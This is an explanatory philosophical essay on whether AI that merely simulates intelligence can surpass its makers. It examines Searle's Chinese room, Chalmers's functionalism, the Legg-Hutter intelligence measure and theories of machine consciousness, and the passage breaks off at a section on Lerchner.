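# Whether machines that merely model intelligence can be more intelligent than their makers

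## What exactly is the claim?

A superintelligence would be an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Writers on the subject most often expect it to arise through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better AI system, which builds a better one in turn. If that process sped up and left human intelligence far behind, they would call the result an intelligence explosion. Some philosophers, computer scientists and essayists reject the prospect because they think a computer only models intelligence, however fast or large it becomes. Since a model is not the thing modelled, they conclude that a machine cannot be more intelligent than the people who made it, or improve itself until it is.

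Spelled out, the argument has five premises and two conclusions:

1. A computer running an AI program only models intelligence.
2. A model of a thing lacks the properties of the thing. A computer model of a storm is not wet.
3. Any intelligence that shows in a machine's output comes from the machine's makers.
4. A product cannot contain more than its maker put into it.
5. People could build real intelligence only if they understood how intelligence works, and they do not.
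6. So no machine can be more intelligent than its makers.
7. So no machine can begin a chain of ever better machines that ends in superintelligence.

The seven lines make up three arguments, and each could hold even if the other two failed. They look like a single chain of reasoning because most authors assert only two or three of the lines and leave the rest to the reader.

### Three arguments in one

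The simulation argument consists of the first two premises. *Artificial Intelligence Simulation, Not Synthesis*, an essay in the magazine Skeptic, bases it on two meanings of "artificial". Artificial light is physically the same as natural light, whereas artificial grass only resembles grass. The essay says that most AI is artificial in the second sense, and that "confusion between simulation and synthesis is the root of a lot of muddled thinking." The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, in Mind Matters' *Computers Are No Smarter Than Tinkertoys*, endorses the philosopher Edward Feser's comparison of AI to stage magic. The illusionists Penn and Teller can astonish an audience, but nobody concludes that they do real magic, because everyone knows what sort of methods they use. Feser calls building a computer "a clever exercise in simulation, nothing more". The best-known version of the same idea among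 philosophers is John Searle's.

If the argument is sound, a machine has no intelligence, so it can't have more than its makers. But this alone doesn't limit what the machine can do. A machine that designs a better machine has to be good at designing, and the argument limits that ability only if good design requires real intelligence, a premise that needs its own defence.

Only the source argument, premises 3 and 4, implies a ceiling on a machine's intelligence. If a machine has at most the intelligence its maker put in, then any machine it builds has at most as much as it does, so intelligence never increases along the chain. The idea goes back to Ada Lovelace in the nineteenth century. It also appears in the Mind Matters piece, a few lines after the stage magic. Feser imagines a computer built from Tinkertoys, a construction set of wooden rods, and says that without its designers' intentions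 it is a heap of moving sticks. He concludes that "the intelligence is all in the designers and users of the computer." The piece's two arguments are hard to reconcile, because the stage magic argument implies that the machine has no intelligence, while the source argument allows it to have as much as its makers.

The understanding argument, premise 5, has the most modest conclusion. It would show only that people cannot build intelligence until they understand how it works, and it sets no limit on what they could build after that. The Skeptic essay allows that creating intelligence is not impossible in the way a perpetual motion machine is, and suggests that it may be more like a crewed mission to the surface of the sun. It also gives the standard reply that the Wright brothers flew without copying the mechanics of birds.

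Peter Kassan makes all three arguments in his July 2024 Skeptic essay, *Chatbots and the Pursuit of Artificial General Intelligence*. He uses the magician again, remarking that no one thinks better illusions bring us nearer to real magic. He holds that whatever intelligence a chatbot displays belongs to the texts it has taken in. He also writes, "We have no idea how it all works", about the way human thought becomes speech. Kassan asks whether credit for the texts should pass from their authors to the machine after one encyclopedia, or three, or three thousand, and he means the answer to be "never". But three thousand encyclopedias hold far more than any one of their authors knew, so even a machine that contained only its sources could surpass each of the people who wrote them.

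*Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019), by Peter Denning and Ted Lewis, mixes the simulation and understanding arguments in a different way. Denning and Lewis rank machines by what they can learn and, after listing successes from speech recognition to chess, write that "none of these machines is the slightest bit intelligent". This is the conclusion of the simulation argument, but they base it partly on the understanding argument, since they think general intelligence depends on human communities and on language "in ways we still do not understand". From there they conclude that human intelligence is not computable. That claim is much stronger than their evidence supports, because it means that no possible program could compute human intelligence, and a survey of the machines that existed in 2019 cannot establish that. They also say that their ranking does not use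 a definition of intelligence, so it is hard to see how it could show that a machine has none.

Some people accept one of the three arguments without the others. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, denies that AI can think but grants that it can produce text and images, often faster and more skillfully than people can, and reach solutions its programmers did not foresee. This position is close to the simulation argument, and it sets no limit on how well AI can perform.

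### Performance and understanding

The Vatican's note can combine these views because it distinguishes two uses of the word "intelligence". The word has a functional sense when applied to AI, referring to the tasks a system can carry out, but refers to a faculty of the whole person when applied to people. Most of the dispute involves a similar distinction between intelligence as performance and intelligence as understanding. Performance is the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many settings, judged by results. Understanding is a grasp of what one's thoughts and words mean, which some think requires consciousness.

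In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) argues that only understanding counts as intelligence. He takes intelligence to be the capacity to form abstract concepts, join them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. In his view, skill at mathematics or science results from that capacity but is distinct from it. He argues that defining intelligence by skill is like defining gold as a yellowish metal, which would include pyrite. He also argues that machine learning programs, although they learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, still respond only to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning.

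Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, had taken the opposite approach in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and abstraction, whichever capacities those turn out to be. They object that defining intelligence as abstract thinking only moves the problem, since someone must then define abstract thinking. They add that an intelligence that pursued no goal would be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

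The difference between these uses of the word matters to the seven lines, whichever use is correct. "Only models intelligence" is most plausible when it means that the machine understands nothing. The last line, about chains of better machines, concerns what machines can accomplish. Moving from understanding to performance changes the subject, so the argument needs a reason to think that a machine's lack of understanding limits what it can accomplish.

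### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter surveyed definitions by psychologists and distilled them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula, which has become the standard formal version of intelligence as performance:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

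- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. A program can be an agent, and so can a person pressing keys.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get. A game, a puzzle or a job can each be an environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
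- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits counts for about a thousandth and one of 20 bits for about a millionth.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

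In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. With biased coins it may be better to guess none or two, and an agent that notices the bias and changes its guess will collect more coins, and so have a higher V, than one that does not. The weights favour simple environments because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

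The formula is a definition but not a usable test. No program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls this the measure's major downside. The length of the shortest program also depends on the computer it is written for, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of this reference machine "highly nontrivial". Legg and Hutter point out that switching machines changes every program length by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. Still, each bit doubles or halves a weight, so two agents with similar scores could swap ranks.

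The formula has no term for how an agent works inside or who built it. By this measure, "more intelligent than its maker" means that the machine's Υ is higher than the maker's. The simulation argument cannot affect that comparison. The source argument would have to show that a machine can never score higher than its maker, and nothing in the definition implies that. Legg and Hutter do not even assume that people score well. They note that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses and that some learning algorithms might do better.

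### More intelligent than whom, and at what?

"More intelligent" can mean better at one task, better at many, or better at nearly all. "Maker" can mean the programmer, the whole team, or humanity, meaning everyone whose work went into the machine. Combining these gives nine different claims, and a chess program can satisfy some of them without satisfying the others.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion and the strongest living player. At that one task it was better than any programmer who had worked on it, and better than the team. It is less clear whether it was better at chess than humanity as a whole, because it relied on knowledge that generations of players had accumulated, and it never played against all of them working together.

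If intelligence is measured over a wider range of tasks, the answer reverses, whoever the maker is. Deep Blue could only play chess. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone had changed the rules, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, while Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers intervened. Its universal intelligence is very low because it earns a high reward in one environment and little anywhere else, and that environment has almost no weight in the total. If the rules of chess took 1,000 bits to write down, its weight would have about 300 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would score higher. If intelligence means understanding, Feser would say that Deep Blue had none.

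So "Deep Blue was more intelligent than its makers" is true, doubtful or false depending on what the speaker means. Superintelligence corresponds to the most demanding of the nine claims, that a machine is better than all of humanity at nearly everything. The ability of a single, ordinary person lies between that and the chess program's. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that language models have already reached this middle level, which they say requires ability in many domains (breadth) and strong performance within them (depth). Johnson reports for the University of California that Chen thinks the debate often confuses this kind of general intelligence with superintelligence.

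Machine intelligence may not fit on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others. A weighted total like Υ would still rank such a system above or below a person, but it would leave out most of what we want to know about how their abilities differ.

### How current systems learn

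Deep Blue's makers wrote its rules by hand, so it is fairly easy to say what they put in. Most current AI systems are made differently. A neural network is a large collection of simple, connected units called nodes. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one node affects the next. To teach a network to recognise faces, a trainer collects photographs labelled with the right names. The network produces a name for a photograph, and the training program measures how far off it was. A procedure called back propagation then works out how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. After many rounds the network names the faces in the collection correctly, and the trainer hopes that it will also recognise those people in new pictures. No one has written a rule for recognising a face. Training produces an enormous table of numbers, and, as the American Scientist column notes,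 it is very difficult to explain from such a table how the network reached a given answer.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a piece of text. During training, each prediction is checked against the token that actually comes next. To write, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to Skeptic, it learned from about 500 billion tokens and took up to 2,048 tokens into account for each prediction. Its developers wrote the training program, but what the model picked up about language and the world came from the writing of a vast number of other people. "The maker" of such a system could therefore mean the development team or humanity, and the two are very different.

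Reinforcement learning doesn't need a collection of right answers. The system acts, receives a reward when things go well, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. Legg and Hutter use the same set-up of agent, environment and reward. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and training made it more likely to play the moves that had led to a win. Its makers gave it the rules of each game and a method of learning, but no human games. It reached grandmaster level at chess in 9 hours and at the Japanese game shogi in 12, and learned Go in 13 days. Developers now apply reinforcement learning to language models as well, for instance by rewarding a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a computer program that passes its tests.

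## Is a simulated intelligence an intelligence?

The simulation argument applies to anything a computer does by running a program. This includes systems that learn, such as AlphaZero and GPT-3, because a trained network on a computer is still a program. Philosophers usually discuss the version that Searle (1980) gave in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. The article contains two arguments that readers often treat as one: a thought experiment about a man in a room, and a comparison with storms and fires.

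### The Chinese room

Searle wanted to refute what he called strong AI, the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He did not object to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for testing theories of the mind. His example was a group of programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader will answer no. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they held a description of what normally happens in restaurants.

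The thought experiment puts a person in the computer's place:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first. He can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back.
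4. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules the program, and the symbols he hands back answers.
5. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

In John Searle's Chinese room, a man answers questions about Chinese stories by following a program's rules, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since the man does everything a computer running the program would do, Searle concludes that the computer wouldn't understand the stories either. A program works on the shapes of symbols, so it has syntax but no semantics. It lacks intentionality, the property of being about something, as a thought of hamburgers is about hamburgers.

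Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the program performs perfectly, because nobody would think that a room giving poor answers understood Chinese. The argument therefore shows at most that a machine could perform as well as a person without understanding anything. It cannot show that a machine will perform worse.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stacks of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by having the man memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system is now inside him and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either. Someone might respond that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the English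 subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that the systems reply would attribute understanding to too many things, including the stomach, which also processes information at some level of description but which nobody thinks understands anything.

The memorising step relies on the inference that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. That inference is weak, because a computer can simulate a second computer that may open files the first cannot read. The philosopher David Chalmers defends the systems reply along these lines in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012). In his view, the man who memorises the program contains two separate systems, and we should no more expect him to share the other system's experiences than those of an ant that has crawled into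 his skull. David Cole reversed the thought experiment in 1984, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious. The neurons would wrongly find it implausible that together they understood English.

These replies show a gap in Searle's proof, but they don't show that the room understands Chinese, and most people still feel that it doesn't. It is unclear how far to trust that intuition, given the scale of the computation. GPT-3 does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about 350 billion. Working by hand at one operation a second, Searle would need about 11,000 years to produce a single token. He could fairly reply that speed makes no difference in principle, but then his argument has to rest on the principle about syntax rather than on our intuition about a man with a rule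 book.

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that large language models fatally undermine Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. If that's right, it can't be merely because they learn from examples, since Searle meant his argument to cover any formal principles put into a computer. He even considered a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined the man in the room running it by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and denied that either the man or the pipes would understand Chinese.

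### Storms, fires and milk

Later in the article, Searle makes a comparison with storms that doesn't depend on the room. He points out that a computer can simulate a rainstorm or a five-alarm fire, but nobody expects the simulation to drench them or burn down the neighbourhood, and he asks why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand. A simulation needs only the right input and output and a program that turns one into the other, while duplication also needs the causal powers of the original. A computer can't produce milk by simulating lactation or sugar by simulating photosynthesis. Searle thinks that understanding depends on biology in the same way, a view now known as biological naturalism.

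Searle says that brains are machines and that they think. He accepts that an artefact with nerve cells sufficiently like ours would think as well, and that some quite different chemistry might also produce thought. Whether it would is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. So even if Searle is right about everything, he has excluded only minds that consist in running a program. His article doesn't support the argument in the seven lines, which concludes that *no machine* can be more intelligent than its makers.

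The comparison also falls short for computers, because it shows only that a simulation does not produce actual wetness or heat. Extending it to intelligence requires assuming that intelligence is like wetness in this respect, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Synthetic diamonds and simulated sums

The philosopher John Haugeland compared artificial intelligence to artificial diamonds in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. An artificial diamond can be a fake, such as a piece of glass cut to look like a diamond, or a real diamond made in a laboratory by pressing carbon into the right crystal. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) uses the same example and proposes that AI should aim at synthetic intelligence, which would be real intelligence with an unusual origin.

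The laboratory diamond, like the artificial light in the Skeptic essay, is both artificial and real, but this doesn't show that an artificial intelligence would be real intelligence. We can tell real diamonds from fakes because we know that a diamond is a particular arrangement of carbon atoms. Origin does matter for some other things. Daniel Dennett noted that even a chemically perfect imitation of Château Latour is a fake, because only wine from that estate counts, whereas vodka counts as vodka whoever makes it. To apply Haugeland's distinction to machines, we have to know what intelligence consists of and whether a program can provide it.

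Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter, who reprinted Searle's essay in their anthology *The Mind's I*, are associated with the most direct reply to the storm example. They hold that a simulation of some things, including calculation, is another instance of the thing. Suppose a programmer simulates a pocket calculator on a laptop. A user clicks 17 × 23 on the simulated keys and the display shows 391. That is the correct product, and the user doesn't need a physical calculator to get it. Rapaport makes the more general point that a computer running an algorithm for arithmetic really does arithmetic, and one running an algorithm for composing in the style of Bach really writes music, whether or not the music is good.

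A laptop's simulation of a plastic calculator can do everything the original could, whether or not either of them really calculates. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that, on the view Searle called weak AI, what looks like calculation in a computer is only "as-if calculation". Searle makes a similar point about a computer that prints "4" when someone types in a question about 2 plus 2. The machine has no idea that "4" means four, and the meaning is in the users' minds. But the same is true of the plastic calculator, so either both it and the simulation really calculate or neither does.

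### Organisational invariants

Chalmers offers a general rule for distinguishing cases like the storm from cases like the calculator. Every system has what he calls a causal topology, which is the pattern in which its parts affect one another, regardless of what they are made of. An engineer who replaces a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one preserves the causal topology as long as the same calls go through in the same way. A property is an organisational invariant if every change that preserves the causal topology also preserves the property. These changes include moving the system, stretching it, and replacing small parts with others that respond identically, such as a neuron with a silicon chip.

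Most properties depend on more than causal topology. An aircraft on the ground can have the same causal topology as it had in the air, but it isn't flying. If someone replaced the parts of a digestive system one by one with pieces of metal, keeping the pattern of causes and effects, at some point the system would stop breaking down food. A computer simulation can reproduce its target's causal topology and nothing else about it. Chalmers therefore concludes that a simulation replicates the target's organisational invariants and merely simulates its other properties.

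This assumes that a running program really has the causal organisation in question, rather than our reading it in. Searle later denied this, arguing that under a suitable interpretation any object implements any program, and that the wall of his room implements the word processor WordStar. Chalmers answers with a definition on which a physical system implements a computation only if its states correspond to those of the computation and each one reliably causes the right next state. This must hold for every state the system could be in, including those it never enters. A computation with 1,000 parts that can each take 10 values has 10^1000 possible overall states, and the wall would have to produce the right successor for all of them. Anyone can find a correspondence that fits what the wall did over ten minutes, but it will almost certainly be wrong about what the wall would have done next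 if its state had been different.

The definition also bears on the claim that programs are only syntax. Chalmers agrees that a program is a syntactic object. A running computer, however, is a physical system in which voltages change other voltages, much as neurons affect other neurons. Searle thinks the water pipes have the form of a brain without its causal powers, while Chalmers thinks they have the brain's causal organisation in an unusual material. They disagree over whether understanding depends only on how the parts affect one another or also on what the parts are.

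Chalmers's argument that having a mind depends on organisation has two parts. The first concerns learning, perception and belief, which he calls psychological properties. He holds that their causal roles define them. Learning, for example, is changing one's later behaviour in certain ways because of what has happened, and anything with the right organisation will do that. He makes an exception for properties that depend partly on the surroundings, such as knowing that it is raining, which requires that it is in fact raining. The second part concerns feelings, which are harder to account for because they don't seem to be defined by causal roles at all.

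### Six cases

| Case | What the simulation produces | Is that the real thing? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Figures for wind, pressure and rain | No | A storm consists of moving air and water |
| Stomach | Figures for acid, proteins and sugars | No | Digestion breaks down actual food |
| Calculator | Digits | Yes | A sum is correct in any medium |
| Chess player | Moves in chess notation | Yes | A move is a choice among legal positions, and naming it is enough to make it |
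| Theorem prover | A list of formulas | Yes | A proof is a series of steps that each follow by a rule, and anyone can check them |
| Pain | Wincing, and reports of pain | The reports are real; the feeling is in dispute | Nobody has settled whether feeling depends on organisation alone |

A simulation's output is always information, so it fails in the first two rows, where we wanted rain or digested food. Even so, a meteorologist can get a real forecast from a simulated storm. In the next three rows, the output we wanted was itself information.

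In 1948 Alan Turing described a chess program on paper for a person to carry out by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the operator need not know the rules of chess or even that there is a game, which raises the question of whether the operator, the whole system or nobody is playing. If playing requires enjoying the game or knowing that it is one, the answer may be nobody. Playing also requires an opponent who accepts the operator's slips of paper as moves, but a loss to the program is as real as any other.

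Pain is the hard case. In 1974 Lawrence Davis described a giant robot in which telephone lines and offices full of people do the work of the nervous system, and asked whether it would be in pain when the offices passed on the right messages. Most people intuitively think it wouldn't, but Chalmers argues that it would. Suppose that silicon and neurons with the same causal organisation produced different experiences. A surgeon could then fit a silicon copy beside one circuit in someone's brain and add a switch between them. Each flip would change the person's experience, say from red to blue, but everything downstream of the circuit would go on as before, so the person would never notice, remember or mention any change. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that systems with the same causal organisation have the same experiences.

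The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad calls the argument invalid in *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012). He compares thinking to heating. A simulated furnace can warm only a simulated house, and he says we imagine that thinking is different only because nobody but the thinker can observe it. Chalmers's argument does assume that noticing is a matter of function. Someone who believes that feeling can vary independently of function will accept that the colours might change without affecting what the person says. So the argument will convince mainly those already inclined to its conclusion, and the last row of the table remains undecided.

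### When does a simulation become a realisation?

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, think that much of the dispute comes from using "simulation" for several different relations. Ryota Kanai works at the company Araya in Tokyo, and Shuqin Ma is a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai. They separate four relations:

- **External simulation.** An observer reads the states of one system as standing for those of another. A climate model simulates a storm because people read its variables as pressure, temperature and wind speed.
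- **Implementation.** The states of a physical system match those of a computation and go on matching from step to step, over the whole range of inputs. A recording of one run doesn't qualify.
- **Intrinsic realisation.** The system implements the computation, and the states in the match are its own. Each must be a real division in the system that affects how it responds when someone interferes with it. A clever code that an observer lays over the system is not enough.
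- **Duplication.** The system reproduces the physical make-up of the original as well as its organisation.

A computer could both simulate a brain externally and realise its organisation, because external simulation depends on how people interpret the machine, while realisation depends on the machine itself. Knowing that something is a simulation therefore does not establish whether it is also a realisation. A machine that fails to duplicate a brain may still realise its organisation.

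A toy system from the paper illustrates the difference between behaviour and realisation. It has two internal variables, x and y, each 0 or 1. At every step it receives an input u, also 0 or 1. The new x is the old y, and the new y is 1 if the old x and u differ and 0 otherwise. An observer sees only x. If both variables start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, the observer sees 0, 0, 1, 0.

An engineer could build this with two memory registers that update each other, or with a table that lists the right output for every possible series of inputs. The two devices look identical from outside until someone interferes with them. Setting y to 0 after the first step changes the registers' output to 0, 0, 0, 0. The table has no component that corresponds to y, so the same change can't be made to it. Kanai and Ma say that the registers realise the original organisation and that the table doesn't,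 even though its outputs are all correct.

Kanai and Ma's main result is conditional. Suppose that some property Q of a conscious brain B depends only on the brain's intrinsic organisation K(B), so that Q(B) = F(K(B)) for some rule F. If a machine M realises the same organisation, then K(M) and K(B) have the same structure, F gives the same answer for both, and Q(M) = Q(B). Kanai and Ma say that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. Given this result, a critic can't object only that the machine is a simulation, but has to name something in the brain that the machine lacks and explain why consciousness needs it.

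The result doesn't show that consciousness depends on organisation, or that any existing computer has the right kind. According to integrated information theory, for instance, consciousness depends on the physical cause-and-effect structure of the hardware, which a perfect simulation could lack. Both the people who say that organisation is enough and their opponents still have to prove their case. Kanai and Ma also leave open how detailed the match between the two organisations has to be, and few machines would ever qualify if it had to extend to single molecules.

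Most AI systems don't simulate a brain. An external simulation needs a target, and AlphaZero's numbers don't represent the states of any Go player. GPT-3's developers did not set out to copy the organisation of anyone's brain either. Chalmers's principle carries properties over only between systems with the same organisation, so it can't be used to show that such a system understands what a person understands. It is also odd to say that AlphaZero "only models" a player, because it does play Go, and calling it a model doesn't identify what, if anything, it lacks that human players have.

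### Intelligence as a way of being

*AGI as Second Being* (Wang and Ji, 2025) argues that intelligence is a way of existing rather than a function. In their view, a system that performs well at many tasks has breadth, but breadth without depth is imitation. Depth requires three things. The system must generate new structures, such as concepts and rules, and show why they are better than the old ones. It must coordinate these into reasons, so that it can resolve contradictions and explain its answers. And it must sustain an identity over time, so that it can explain why it changes its mind. Wang and Ji name Legg and Hutter among those who mistake breadth for intelligence.

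Wang and Ji reject the view that function is enough for intelligence. They argue that two systems could behave identically while one coordinates reasons and the other only parrots them. Their example is an oracle in a library of every possible book, who answers any question by instantly fetching the book with the correct answer. They say the oracle isn't intelligent because it generates nothing. They see the right kind of intelligence in a child who makes up a new rule for a ball game, persuades the other children to adopt it and later helps to revise it, but not in a student who has memorised a textbook.

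The examples do not support the claim about identical behaviour. A library of every possible book holds a wrong answer for every right one, so nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the book, and the story leaves out how the oracle chooses. The memorising student doesn't behave like one who understands, because in the paper's description he falters as soon as someone alters the question slightly. A wide enough range of environments would reveal this difference in performance.

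Wang and Ji also want their theory to be falsifiable, so they propose tests. A system could show that it generates structures by inventing and justifying scientific hypotheses, mathematical conjectures or rules for games. It could show coordination by reconciling contradictory evidence, and continuity by keeping or explaining its commitments over a long series of conversations. These are good tests, and harder than most benchmarks, but they test what a system does. If passing them is what counts, then two systems that behave identically must pass or fail together, and the three conditions describe a demanding kind of performance. If a system could pass them all and still be a mere imitation, the tests can't detect what the theory is about, and the theory isn't falsifiable in the way Wang and Ji want.

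Wang and Ji could give up the tests and hold that real intelligence has an inner side that no behaviour reveals. This position would be consistent and close to what Searle and Harnad believe. It would also make intelligence a kind of understanding, and leave open how well a machine without that understanding could perform. Wang and Ji do not think intelligence is impossible for machines, however. They judged that the language models of 2025 fell short of it, but the "second being" of their title is a possible future AI that meets all three conditions.

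### What follows for each sense of intelligence

If intelligence means performance, the simulation argument fails. A person at a keyboard and a perfect simulation of that person would have the same score on Legg and Hutter's measure, which doesn't depend on how an agent works inside. Even the lookup table would match the registers, although a table is an impractical way to build anything general because it needs about 10^30 entries to cover just 100 successive inputs of 0 or 1.

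Simulating something doesn't limit a machine to that thing's abilities either. A programmer who simulates an eight-digit pocket calculator can give it a thousand-digit display, and it will then do sums that the original can't. A chain of ever better machines depends on the ability to design, and a design is information, like a proof or a chess move, so a computer that produces a better chip design has produced a real one. The storm comparison does apply to manufacturing the chip and supplying it with electricity, which someone still has to do, and to some research. A simulated chemistry experiment can show what the model's equations imply, but only a real experiment can show that the equations are wrong.

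If intelligence means understanding, the question is unsettled. Searle argues that a computer understands nothing just by running a program. If he is right, everyone who worked on the computer has more understanding than it gets from its program. Chalmers argues that a computer with the right organisation would understand as we do, though that alone doesn't tell us whether any present system does. The fact that a simulated storm isn't a storm doesn't favour either view, because both can explain it consistently.

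Even Searle accepts that a machine can have abilities without understanding. "My desk adding machine has calculating capacities, but no intentionality," he writes, and he thinks a system could have human capacities in some area without any intentionality. So his article doesn't supply the premise still needed for the case against superintelligence, which is that a machine without understanding could not outdo people or design better machines.

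## Would a lack of consciousness limit what a machine can do?

To show that a machine without understanding would fall short of people, a critic needs a theory on which consciousness contributes something to performance that no unconscious process could. The obvious candidates are theories on which digital computers aren't conscious, since according to each of them brains have something that computers lack.

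### Consciousness and staying alive

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly guesses what is causing the signals it receives. It predicts the next signals, compares them with the ones that arrive, and adjusts its guesses to reduce the error. In his view, our conscious perceptions are the content of these guesses. Some of the guesses are about the body's internal state, such as its blood pressure, and the brain uses them more to keep that state within survivable limits than to find out what it is. He thinks emotions depend on guesses of this kind, which would explain why emotions feel good or bad.

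Every cell also keeps itself alive by continually rebuilding its own parts, a process biologists call autopoiesis, whereas a computer doesn't make itself. Seth concludes that what a brain does probably can't be cleanly separated from what it is made of, as software can be from hardware. For example, neuroscientists usually treat a neuron's electrical spikes as signals, but one recent study found that some spikes also protect the cell from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A silicon part that copied only the signals would not provide that protection.

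None of this proves that computers are unconscious, and Seth says his case may be entirely wrong. Like Legg and Hutter, he defines intelligence by what a system can do, and he thinks it plausible that the laws of nature allow intelligence without consciousness. But he suggests that biology could affect what a system can do. Nitric oxide, which carries messages between neurons, spreads freely through cell membranes, so silicon replacements would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. If engineers left it out, the artificial brain might behave differently from the original. He also notes that AI has struggled to generalise quickly to new situations, monitor its own thinking and learn from little data, abilities that seem closely connected with consciousness in people.

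These observations are far from establishing a limit on what machines can do. An artificial brain that behaves differently from a human one need not behave worse, and most AI developers aren't trying to copy a brain. Even if people use consciousness to generalise, a machine might do it some other way, just as a crane lifts things without muscles. Seth accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation may count as real intelligence, because intelligence is about doing. He also mentions the biologist Michael Levin's more radical suggestion that living material gives access to abilities that silicon may never have. If Levin is right, there is some limit. But until someone identifies one of these abilities, we can't tell whether a machine would need it to outdo people or to design a better machine.

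### The same behaviour without the experience

*Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes integrated information theory (IIT), in which consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, and not on computational or distinctively biological properties. Roughly, a system has integrated information if the whole constrains its own states in ways that its parts, taken separately, would not. According to IIT, there is an experience wherever integrated information reaches a maximum, and the experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects there. Under IIT, a network in which signals only run forward has no consciousness, while one with the right physical loops has some, whatever it is made of.

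Suppose a small network with loops runs for ten steps. An engineer could build ten copies of it in a row, each passing its results to the next, with no signal going back. For any ten inputs, the row gives the same outputs as the original. According to integrated information theory (IIT), the looped network may have a little consciousness, but the row has none.

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) apply integrated information theory (IIT) to computers. They consider pairs of systems built from simple units that are either on or off. In each pair, one system is a basic stored-program computer that simulates the other and matches its function exactly. Under IIT, the two can still differ in consciousness, whatever function the simulated system performs. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could reproduce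 a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons in their brain, without reproducing their experience.

So IIT implies no limit on a machine's performance. If a computer can match any system's function, then a lack of consciousness can't stop it from matching a brilliant designer's. IIT is intensely controversial, but this part of the result would hold even if the theory were refuted, because the exact match between the two systems is a fact about their circuits, not about experience. A machine that simulated a whole brain might be too slow or expensive to be useful, but a conscious machine could have the same engineering problem.

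### Computation and the mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that no computer could become conscious by running a program, because a physical process counts as a computation only when a conscious being describes it as one. He works at Google DeepMind but says his findings do not reflect its views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

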